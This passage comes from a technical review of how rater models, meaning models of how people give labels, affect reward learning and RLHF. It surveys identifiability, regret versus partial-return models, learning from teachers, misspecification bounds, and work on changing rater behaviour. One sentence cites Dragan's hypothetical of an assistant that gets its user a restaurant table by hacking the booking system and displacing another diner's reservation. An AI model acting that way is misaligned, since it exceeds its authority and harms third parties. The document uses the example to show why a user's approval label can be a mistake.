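Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that a general version of this problem exists in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain a person's behavior with a reward and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into behavior, so it covers the person's skill, habits and errors. A rater model similarly turns a reward into labels. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

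Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. This is true because one possible planner produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward from the behavior. For any policy the observer then adopts, some reward makes that policy fall short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

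The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts out of pure habit. In the second, the person wants only to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds. In the third, the person wants to do anything else, and always fails. Any explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that program.

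Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, which reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the mirror image predicts the same behavior, and its program is hardly any longer. For a rater who wants long answers and usually picks them, the mirror image is a rater who wants short answers but usually picks long ones by mistake.

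The claim that the absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one is less certain. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, with two main arguments. First, a sensible explanation has to include many details about bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about which choices are errors. Study participants gave different answers about what was rational in the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

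These arguments show that a sensible explanation is long, but it might still be the shortest program that produces the behavior if human behavior comes from something like a reward and a planner. The mirror image is a problem either way, because its program is about as short as the sensible explanation's.

### Assumptions and evidence from outside the labels

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which can't be inferred from behavior alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), participants inferred which of two goals another person valued more. In some scenarios, that person didn't understand a feature of the task. Between 70% and 99% of participants answered correctly, depending on the scenario, and allowing for what the other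 person had misunderstood made them more accurate.

Developers make normative assumptions too, often without noticing. If none of the candidate models includes a bias toward length, the developer has already assumed that raters who choose longer answers like length. Some methods state their assumption. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) mentions a method by Gong and Zhang that infers a person's reward together with their false beliefs about what actions do, which limits the possible errors to one kind. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to look for signs of bias in the feedback, and adjusts how rational the rater model assumes the rater is. The paper reports better reward learning even when the detection was imperfect, but also notes a risk of paternalism. If a rater really does like long answers, correcting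 for length bias overrides what the rater wants.

Experiments with a known reward, such as the delivery task of Knox and colleagues, can replace some of these assumptions. To test the effect of length, a developer could pay raters to pick the more accurate of two answers to questions with known solutions, after padding some of the wrong answers. The developer could then estimate $\theta$ from how often raters chose the padded wrong answers. Using that estimate elsewhere still requires assuming that raters make the same error when they judge by their own standards and aren't paid for accuracy.

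Other kinds of behavior can also help. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) compares behavior that people think about with behavior that is nearly automatic. It describes an audit of Facebook's feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. For White users in the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower, and the reverse was true for Black users. But users valued both groups' posts about equally when researchers asked them which posts they wanted to see. The audit did not find this bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, which draw on more deliberate choices. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

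A developer could likewise compare raters' quick labels with labels they gave after reading both answers carefully. If the preference for length shrank, that would be evidence of a mistake. Careful labels cost more, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan's team argues that a small sample of them can show how to correct a large sample of quick ones. The comparison still assumes that people's careful choices are closer to what they want. This seems right for accuracy but is more debatable for humor or charm.

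Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want money and think, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has those two cards. The action is the same even though the two rewards are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behavior. With a human, we would first have to work out what each process in the brain represents.

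Finally, a developer can change what people experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who repeatedly choose among options and learn which ones work. Suppose a user counts 40% of failures as successes. An option that works half the time will then seem to work 70% of the time, and the user will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if it really did. In the simulations, programs that tried to identify the biased users from as many as 800 choices were right half the time, no better than guessing.

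The researchers then made an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts failures more when expecting success, keeps choosing it. About 16 failures in a row were enough to tell the two apart. But the test doesn't work on a user who overlooks a fixed share of successes and sees every failure correctly. Biechy and colleagues also say that so many failures would drive real users away, and that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

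Giving raters more information is a more acceptable intervention. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines an assistant that gets its user a table at a full restaurant by hacking the booking system and replacing someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and approves. If the user withdrew approval after learning how the assistant got the table, we could conclude that the first label was a mistake. A developer could also tell raters that the extra paragraphs in a long answer repeat the earlier ones, and see whether they still choose that answer.

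### A constant that reverses the goal

Even when a developer has the right rater model, unlimited labels may not determine what the policy should do. Knox and colleagues consider labels that follow the rater model exactly and cover every possible pair of stretches of behavior infinitely often. They call the model identifiable if every reward function that fits these labels as well as possible has the same best policies as the true one.

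The partial return model often fails this test. Like a fixed penalty per step, a constant added to every step's reward cancels when both stretches have the same length, so it leaves the probability of every label unchanged but can change the best policy. For example, the vehicle starts four steps from its destination and loses 1 for each step until it arrives. Suppose it has to stop after 100 steps whether or not it has arrived, and the developer's fitted reward is 2 higher than the true one at every step.

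| Reward per step | Total for driving straight there | Total for driving around for 100 steps | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (true) | −4 | −100 | Reach the destination |
| +1 (fitted) | 4 | 100 | Avoid the destination |

The two reward functions have the same log loss on every set of equal-length stretches, including held-out ones. If raters judge by partial return, the partial-return model will predict their choices best, but the developer may still train a vehicle that never arrives.

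The constant does no harm if every run lasts equally long, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's total. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason researchers often fix the length of tasks. The constant is also harmless for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt and gets one score for it. An agent that decides when its task is finished is more like the vehicle, so such tasks need pairs of stretches that differ in length.

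Partial return can also fail when outcomes are partly random. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. If the win is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, which is better than the safe one, but if the win is 9, it is worth −0.5, which is worse. A rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning first, the safe result second and losing last in both cases, so the labels can't show which action is better. A rater who sometimes picks the lower one is more informative, because the frequency of those choices shows how far apart the rewards are.

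Regret is identifiable even without such inconsistency. A stretch has zero regret if every decision in it is among the best available, and positive regret otherwise. A rater who follows the model prefers the stretch with less regret more than half the time. With unlimited labels, we can therefore find the zero-regret stretches, which are exactly those that no other stretch beats in most comparisons. They show which actions are best in each situation. Any reward function that reproduces the label probabilities must give the same stretches zero regret, so it must have the same best actions and policies. This proof works for any rule that favors lower regret more than half the time and splits evenly when regret is equal, so it doesn't need the logistic curve.

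In the vehicle example, the regret model does distinguish the two reward functions. With −1 per step, it predicts a 98% chance that a rater prefers two steps toward the destination to two steps away from it. With +1 per step, it predicts 50%, because the vehicle can keep driving after either stretch. The developer can therefore use the labels to reject the second reward function.

This is a good reason to want raters to judge by regret, but it isn't evidence that they do. The theorem applies only if the labels follow the regret model, and raters in the delivery task gave the starting point about half the weight that model requires. Identifiability guarantees only that, under one rater model, two rewards that call for different policies can't fit the same labels. A different rater model might still fit those labels with a different reward, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

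### Learning from people who are trying to teach

So far, the competing explanations have predicted equally well. Milli and Dragan (2019) found in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that a model can fit people's behavior better than a rival without inferring reward any better.

They used an experiment in which 60 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, moved through small grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. The other tiles came in three colors, and each color was either safe or deducted 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible rewards. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others learned that someone else would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would get that person's points as a bonus. These participants often visited several safe colors or looped over safe tiles to show that the tiles were safe.

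Milli and Dragan then had a simulated robot guess the reward from each route. In one version, the robot used a simple model in which people try to earn points, with some noise. In the other, it used a teaching model in which people also choose moves that help an observer infer the reward.

When participants were trying to teach, the teaching model fit their routes better, but the robot that used it inferred the reward slightly less accurately than the robot with the simple model, though the difference could be chance. When participants were only earning points, the robot with the teaching model was again less accurate. That combination was the least accurate of the four, and significantly less accurate than the simple model with participants who were trying to teach.

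The teaching model is risky because it leads a robot to draw strong conclusions from what people don't do. In another of Milli and Dragan's examples, a robot watches a person walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker uses the grass half the time, but a teacher always does, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that grass is allowed and then sees the person stay on the pavement. The probability falls to one third under the simple model and to zero under the teaching model. If grass is allowed and the person was an ordinary walker, a robot using the teaching model will be certain, wrongly, that grass is forbidden.

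Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. They assume that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person its model describes. The proof compares the payoffs of four pairs, in three steps:

| This pair | does at least as well as this pair | because |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and teaching-model robot | Teacher and simple-model robot | the teaching-model robot responds best to teachers |
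| Teacher and simple-model robot | Ordinary person and simple-model robot | teaching, by definition, works at least as well with this robot as ordinary behavior does |
| Ordinary person and simple-model robot | Ordinary person and teaching-model robot | the simple-model robot responds best to ordinary people |

Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person.

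According to this ranking, the robot with the teaching model should still have done at least as well as the robot with the simple model when people were trying to teach. It did so in simulations, where the teachers followed the teaching model exactly. Real participants didn't follow it exactly, and it was the better description of only 70% of those who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the robot's accuracy fell to 90%, still higher than that of the robot with the simple model. People must therefore have departed from the teaching model in other ways that the researchers did not identify.

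They also tried to improve the robot's guesses with a mixed model, in which each move has some chance of coming from the teaching model and otherwise comes from the simple one. A 50% chance fit best, and much better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses did not improve. Even a mixture with 1% of one model and 99% of the other fit far better than a pure model. This suggests that much of the improvement in fit came from a few moves to which the pure models gave almost no probability. Giving such moves a small probability avoids a very large log loss, but may not change which reward seems most likely.

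The study is limited as evidence about raters because it used demonstrations instead of labels and measured fit on the same routes used to choose the parameters. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the result, because the models had only a few parameters.

### A better predictor that infers worse

Milli and Dragan also give an abstract example with nine data points in which the better predictor is worse at inference. We can adapt it to raters. Three raters want warm answers and six want blunt ones. Each compares a warm answer with a blunt one and may call a tie.

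| | Picks warm | Tie | Picks blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the three who want warmth | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Labels from the six who want bluntness | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, if the rater wants warmth | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if the rater wants bluntness | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if the rater wants warmth | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, if the rater wants bluntness | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

To score prediction, we take what each rater wants as known and multiply the probabilities of the nine labels. This gives the predictive likelihood:

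$$\text{Model 1: } \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = 0.0033, \qquad \text{Model 2: } \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5 = 0.0008.$$

Model 1 is four times better. It matches the observed frequencies exactly, so no other model could score higher.

To score inference, we look only at the labels and calculate how probable each rater's true want is. Milli and Dragan start from a prior in which both wants are equally likely. If a rater picks an answer, both models identify the want with certainty, so only the three ties matter. After a tie, model 1 gives each want a probability of 1/2, while model 2 gives warmth 1/3 and bluntness 2/3. One of the ties came from a rater who wants warmth and two came from raters who want bluntness, so the inferential likelihoods are

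$$\text{Model 1: } \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.125, \qquad \text{Model 2: } \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = 0.148.$$

Model 2 is better. The last expression in the paper contains $(2/3)^3$, which would give 0.099 and reverse the result, but the exponent should be 2 because the data contain only two such ties.

Bayes' rule shows how the rankings can differ. If $m(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a model gives to label $x$ when the rater wants $\theta$, then

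$$\ln m(x\mid\theta) = \ln p(\theta\mid x) + \ln m(x) - \ln p(\theta).$$

The left side is the score for prediction, and the first term on the right is the score for inference. The second term measures how well the model predicts the label when what the rater wants is unknown. The last term is the same for both models. A model can therefore gain on prediction just by matching how common each label is. Raters picked the blunt answer in 4 of the 9 comparisons. With equal priors, model 1 gives that choice a probability of 1/3 and model 2 gives it 1/6, and this difference accounts for all of model 1's lead in prediction.

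The example depends on a prior that is wrong because twice as many raters want bluntness as want warmth. With the correct prior of 1/3 for warmth and 2/3 for bluntness, model 1's inferential likelihood rises to 0.148 and model 2's falls to 0.128. Model 2 had scored higher only because its error about ties happened to offset the error in the prior. Similarly, if a developer fits a reward model that starts with a poor assumption about which rewards are likely, correcting the rater model alone may make the inferred reward worse.

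### When prediction is a safe guide

Prediction would be a safe guide to the reward if several conditions held. One candidate would have to give the true probability of every label for every possible reward, and the developer would need the right prior over rewards. Bayes' rule would then turn that candidate's predictions into the best possible inferences, and with enough labels no other candidate could have a lower log loss. The labels would also have to distinguish any two rewards with different best policies, which comparisons of equal-length stretches can't do if raters judge by partial return. Finally, no other candidate could predict as well as the true one while implying a different reward. Labels alone can't guarantee this, so the developer has to exclude such rivals with a normative assumption, a known reward or some other evidence.

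No candidate will describe real raters exactly, so we need to know how much harm small errors do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in the rater model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong in the worst case, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the harm grows only in proportion to the error. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better inferences than one that treated the person as merely noisy. A rater model may therefore do little harm if it is wrong about how often raters call ties, but it could do a lot if it treats a bias toward length as a preference, even if it predicts ties perfectly.

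A developer who has taught raters a known reward can score inference directly, by measuring how much probability each candidate rater model assigns to that reward given the labels. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models to this score instead of to prediction, but they point out that it is harder to calculate because it requires a sum over every possible reward. Their grids had only eight possible rewards, but with a reward model for chatbot answers, the developer could only compare the taught reward with a short list of alternatives, such as the same reward with a bonus for length.

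## From rater model to policy in control tasks

A developer who has taught raters a reward can check how well each rater model recovers it. The developer can also train a policy on each inferred reward and measure the policy's true return, which is the total taught reward it earns. Knox and colleagues did this with the 1,812 labels from 50 people in the delivery task. The regret model had predicted those labels better than the partial return model.

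### Policies from the delivery labels

The learning program did not know the taught reward. Under each rater model, it fitted six numbers to the labels, such as the cost of a brick square and the penalty for hitting a sheep. The researchers then calculated the best policy for the fitted reward and scored it by

$$\text{normalized return} = \frac{\text{policy's return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{best possible return} - \text{random policy's return}}.$$

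A policy that moves at random scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. Knox and colleagues called any score above 0.9 near-optimal.

The program approximated regret using 70 policies, which the researchers made by generating random rewards and solving the task for each one. They removed any policy that was also best under the true reward, so that the set would not already contain the answer.

To test the effect of the number of labels, they divided the data at random into equal sets and trained a policy on each. With 181 labels or more per set, both rater models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies had slightly higher returns in all but three of the sets. With about 18 to 90 labels per set, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. Its advantage in return was statistically significant with about 36 and 90 labels, but not with about 18.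 In this task, the better rater model mainly reduced the number of labels needed to produce a near-optimal policy.

All the sets came from the same 50 people judging the same map, so the tests show that the result doesn't depend on how the researchers divided the labels, but they don't show that it would hold for other raters. Knox and colleagues don't report keeping each rater's labels in the same fold of the cross-validation that produced the log losses, though splitting them should matter little for rules with one fitted number.

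The choice of pairs had a larger effect than the choice of rater model. The second batch of pairs, which the researchers collected to help partial return, supplied about a fifth of the labels. Without it, the policy's normalized return was −12.7 for partial return and 0.999 for regret. Removing only the pairs in which one stretch ended early gave the same two scores. A van that never finishes loses at least 1 dollar per step on most squares, so a score this far below random probably means the van learned to avoid its destination, as in the example of the added constant. To prevent this, the program also had to assume that the reward after a delivery is zero. That assumption could be wrong if finishing early frees the van for another job.

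The rule with three weights predicted the labels best, but policies trained with the regret model reached the near-optimal threshold at least as often at every training size. This is possibly because the regret model's fixed weights guarantee that enough labels will reveal the best actions, a guarantee that is lost when the weights are fitted. The best predictor therefore did not train the best policy, although with many labels no model could do much better than the others.

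A fitted reward can score well on one map and still be partly wrong, because the best routes on that map may never involve some of the reward's trade-offs. Knox and colleagues therefore tested the fitted rewards on 100 new maps with the same true reward. With about 90 or 362 labels, rewards fitted with the partial-return model fell short of near-optimal performance roughly twice as often as those fitted with the regret model. But the difference in average return across all the maps was not significant at any training size, so the evidence for the regret model is weaker on new maps than on the map that raters judged.

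### Simulated raters who follow the model

The researchers used simulated labels to test how well each rater model would work if people followed it exactly, which can't be tested with real raters. On 100 random maps, each model learned from labels that it had generated itself.

| Labels per map | Maps with a near-optimal policy, regret | Maps with a near-optimal policy, partial return |
|---|---|---|
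| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Regret did better even though each model correctly described its own raters. The gap was larger in some tasks with random outcomes. On ten maps, a risky square gave a reward of 1,000 or -50 with equal probability. Regret produced a near-optimal policy on all ten, while partial return did so on none. Partial return improved with longer stretches, and with stretches of 20 steps it did about as well as regret when the labels had no noise.

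Knox and colleagues also trained each model on labels generated by the other. Both did worse than with their own labels, but the partial return model learned more from regret labels than the regret model learned from partial return labels. Wrongly assuming partial return was therefore less harmful in these simulations than wrongly assuming regret. Milli and Dragan similarly found that it was safer to wrongly assume the simple model, in which a person isn't trying to teach. Real raters in the delivery task were closer to the regret model, so the more harmful mistake is less likely there.

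Partial return can lead to the right policy even when it is the wrong model of the raters. In the earlier example of the vehicle that loses 1 point per step, a partial return model could fit regret labels with a false reward that penalizes only steps away from the destination. A policy trained on that reward will still drive straight to the destination, because every detour loses points.

Other errors in the reward are harmless because they only change its scale. Doubling every reward changes no decision, so a developer who misjudges only how noisy raters are may still get the best policy. But an error that keeps the rewards in the right order can still change the policy. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a plain square and 2 for a brick square, and the van can cross either three plain squares or two brick ones. The plain route is better, with a total penalty of 3 against 4. If the fitted penalty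 for brick is 1.4, the brick route's total seems to be only 2.8, so the van takes it. The fitted reward still ranks plain road above brick, but it understates the difference. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behavior, such as people's demonstrations of a task. Skalse and Abate study errors in models of the people demonstrating in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

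### How much harm a small error can do

Hong and colleagues also study demonstrations. A person with true reward parameters $\theta^*$ acts, and a program picks the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make those actions most likely under an assumed model of the person. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. When the true reward is known, this equals the model's expected log loss minus the noise floor.

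Their pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the program's inferred reward numbers is more than half of the largest possible.

For example, suppose someone turns a dial to its highest setting, and the program infers that the person likes high settings. In fact, people who like low settings behave as the model predicts, except that they strongly favor a tiny range around the observed setting. This range is so narrow that the exception adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, but the only action in the data falls inside it.

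Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions. The construction also doesn't transfer directly to labels. A label usually has only two or three possible values, so a large error can't be confined to a tiny range of them. Small prediction errors can still distort the inferred reward when raters nearly all agree. If 99.9% of raters prefer A and the model predicts 99%, its expected log loss is only 0.007 above the noise floor, but under the logistic rule the predicted share implies a reward difference of 4.6 instead of 6.9.

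Their optimistic theorem limits the damage:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big].$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward numbers, and the right side averages the model's error over the situations $s$ that the person visits. The theorem assumes that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward. This means that the logarithm of the probability, plotted against the reward, bends downward everywhere by at least some amount $c$, so it has at most one peak. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can't make them switch to vanilla.

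Under this condition, the assumed model's average log loss forms a bowl when plotted against the reward numbers. With plenty of data, the inferred reward is at the bottom of the bowl, where the loss can't be below the noise floor. The loss at the true reward is above the noise floor by exactly the model's error, so it is above the bottom by at most that much. Because the sides of the bowl have a minimum steepness, this limits the distance between the two rewards. If $c$ is 1 and the model's error is 0.02, they are at most 0.2 apart. Cutting the error to 0.005 halves that limit.

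This is a good argument for choosing models by log loss, but it depends on $c$. For labels under the logistic rule, the curvature of the log loss with respect to the reward difference is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing A. This is 0.25 when raters split evenly and about 0.01 when 99% agree, so the theorem gives little protection when labels are nearly unanimous. If adding a constant to every step's reward changes no label, the loss is flat in that direction and the theorem gives no protection against that change. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the data determine a single reward.

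Some ordinary behavior also violates the condition. In the paper's small grid example, going up is the best move when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of going up has two peaks.

They also derive upper limits on the KL divergence for particular biases, but these can be too loose to be useful. In one of their simulated grids, a person has five possible actions, the goal is worth 3, and the correct discount factor is 0.98, which makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. For a short-sighted person whose factor is 0.93, the limit is about 1,070. For comparison, assigning a 50% probability to each option in a pair on which everyone agrees gives an excess log loss of 0.69.

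The simulations are therefore better evidence that moderate biases do moderate harm. Some simulated people ignored how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the reward rose less than proportionally with the error in the model.

The researchers also tested data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The reward had one unknown number, the position of the pad. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed good play could infer the wrong position. The researchers trained a second program to imitate all ten players and treated its play as true human behavior. They then started with a model of near-perfect play and gradually mixed in the imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the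 model came closer to human play.

This result is encouraging, but each change in the test moved the model directly toward the correct answer. In practice, a developer may fix one bias in a rater model and leave another that the first had been offsetting. Hong and colleagues also measured errors in the reward, not in the return of a new policy. They explain that in some new environments, even a small disagreement about reward can lead to a large loss.

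### Biased people and the standard model

Chan and colleagues studied larger errors by simulating people with strong biases. Their smallest worlds had 64 possible rewards, and they scored a program by its log loss on the true one. A program that assigns all 64 equal probability scores 4.16. One that treats a biased person as merely noisy can do worse than its initial guess, because it becomes confident in the wrong rewards.

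More data can make this problem worse. If a short-sighted person repeatedly takes a small nearby reward, a program that assumes the person plans for the long term assigns more and more probability to the distant reward having little value. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' optimistic theorem, which allows a large error in the reward when the error in the model is large.

With the correct model, however, biased people often revealed more about their reward than perfectly rational ones did. Every bias that Chan and colleagues tested in random worlds, except one based on prospect theory, had this advantage at some strength. In one of their examples, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right instead, while one who prefers to go slowly stays in lane, so their behavior shows which they prefer.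 These results suggest that developers should try to model biases instead of training them away, but doing so requires knowing which bias a person has.

Learning the bias from the data would avoid that requirement. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from many similar tasks and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge about the person. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since behavior alone can't separate a person's reward from their errors. Using many tasks can help only if the developer also assumes that something, such as the bias, stays the same across them.

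### Changing the rater instead of the model

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to get raters to behave more like the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three methods, mostly in the same delivery task. They showed raters the partial return or regret of each stretch, trained them to calculate one of these quantities, or changed only the question on the screen. Each experiment also had a control group that received none of these.

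The table gives the share of labels that match the target rule without noise. "Better" means that the policies reached the near-optimal mark more often than policies from the control group's labels when the program used the target rule for both.

| Method | Target rule | Labels matched, control | Labels matched, changed group | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
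| Show the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Train raters | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Train raters | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Change the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Change the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

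Showing raters the numbers had a large effect on their labels, but developers can't normally do this because they would already need to know the true reward. The improvement in policies learned with partial return may also have another cause. Pairs in which one stretch ended early made up 46% of the data from people who saw partial returns, but only 21% of the control group's data. Such pairs help partial return whether or not raters see the numbers.

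Training raters is more practical. Raters learned to calculate the target quantity, practiced on 12 pairs with feedback, and then labeled 50 pairs without help. Each group had ten people. Both groups followed their target rule more closely than the control group did, but the partial return group's labels produced worse policies.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to their data, which contained too few of the early endings that partial return needs because they had chosen most stretches at random. When they added 50 simulated labels on pairs in which one stretch reached the destination early, the policies learned with partial return improved for every group. The control group may also have had an accidental advantage. Its labels were closer to regret, and the partial return model can turn such labels into a reward that penalizes every poor move, as in the vehicle example. Training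 raters to ignore where a stretch leads would remove that advantage.

In the new game, raters flew a spaceship and had to learn a different reward after their training. People trained on partial return still applied it. People trained on regret followed regret no more closely than the control group did, and they reported more trouble concentrating, but their labels produced better policies. In another experiment, label fit improved but policies got worse.

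These differences are only suggestive, because the researchers compared the policy curves by eye and had only nine or ten people per group in the training and question experiments. The groups may also have differed in more than their training, because comprehension and attention checks in the first training experiment removed nine of the 19 people in each of the control and partial return groups, but only one of the 11 in the regret group.

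Changing the question is the easiest method. The control group was asked, "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" produced a statistically significant shift in labels toward partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect on how well regret predicted labels, perhaps because people already judged that way.

The results were less predictable when the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. Regret and the change in expected return could now differ because of luck, since the change in expected return also counts how well a gamble turned out. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return. This improved the policies trained with that rule, but the only significant change in the labels was toward a better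 fit with regret. Asking about decision-making had mixed effects on the policies. A developer should therefore test a question on raters before relying on it, because it may not have the effect its wording suggests.

It is also unclear whether these methods change what people want. The researchers intend to change only how raters express a reward, but they taught every rater that reward beforehand, so the experiments can't show whether people's own standards would change. On a seven-point scale where 7 meant "always agreed", people trained on partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while people trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. Some partial return labels may therefore record a calculation that the rater thought was wrong.

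Raters may change their answers even without such training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people sometimes override their judgment when they believe their answers will train an AI system. They also cite a 2026 paper by D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth that treats RLHF as survey design, where the wording of a question is part of the measurement.

A developer could also ask raters to judge outcomes in some comparisons and decisions in others. The two judgments can differ, as when a lottery ticket wins despite being a bad bet. The developer could then fit a single reward function to both sets of labels, using partial return to model outcome judgments and regret to model decision judgments.

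## From label prediction to policy in language models

Chatbot developers can't measure true return as Knox and colleagues did, and most studies of chatbots compare fitted reward models that all assume the logistic rule. These studies can't show which rater model is best, but they are relevant because policy training uses only the reward model's scores. An error in a score affects the policy in the same way whether it comes from a wrong rater model, too few labels or a network that is too small. If one reward model can predict labels better than another and still lead to a worse policy, the same can happen with rater models.

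Suppose a chatbot can give four answers to a prompt, with true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. One reward model swaps the two best answers but ranks the rest correctly, so it orders five of the six possible pairs correctly but gives its highest score to the answer worth 3. A second reward model puts the answer worth 3 last and keeps the others in the right order, so it orders only four pairs correctly but gives its highest score to the best answer. A developer who shows users the highest-scoring of all four answers should prefer the second model, although it is less accurate. But if the chatbot writes only two answers, picked at random from the four, and users see the higher-scoring one, the more accurate model does better, with an average true reward of 3.17 instead of 2.83.

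### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers call this kind of selection best-of-N sampling. The chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one, so the chatbot needs no further training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the answers it picks. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as math, safety and factual accuracy. On most of them, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

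The researchers then had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question from seven other tests, and recorded which answer each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87.

This is good evidence that accuracy predicts best-of-N results, at least for tasks where answers are right or wrong, as in most of the seven tests. It is weaker evidence for tasks that are matters of taste. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak chatbot, because stronger ones got more of the 16 answers right, which left fewer wrong answers for the reward models to avoid.

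A smaller test on counseling dialogue suggests the same. The benchmark *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results, based on only nine reward models (p = 0.067). The best-of-N results were measured by how closely the chosen replies resembled a counselor's wording, which may not be what helps a client.

### Reinforcement learning with the same reward models

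Malik and colleagues also trained 17 policies, each with a different reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Every policy started as Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Most of the reward models also started as a version of Tulu, but three started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different model trained from the same base model.

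| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, labels on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu, labels on other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
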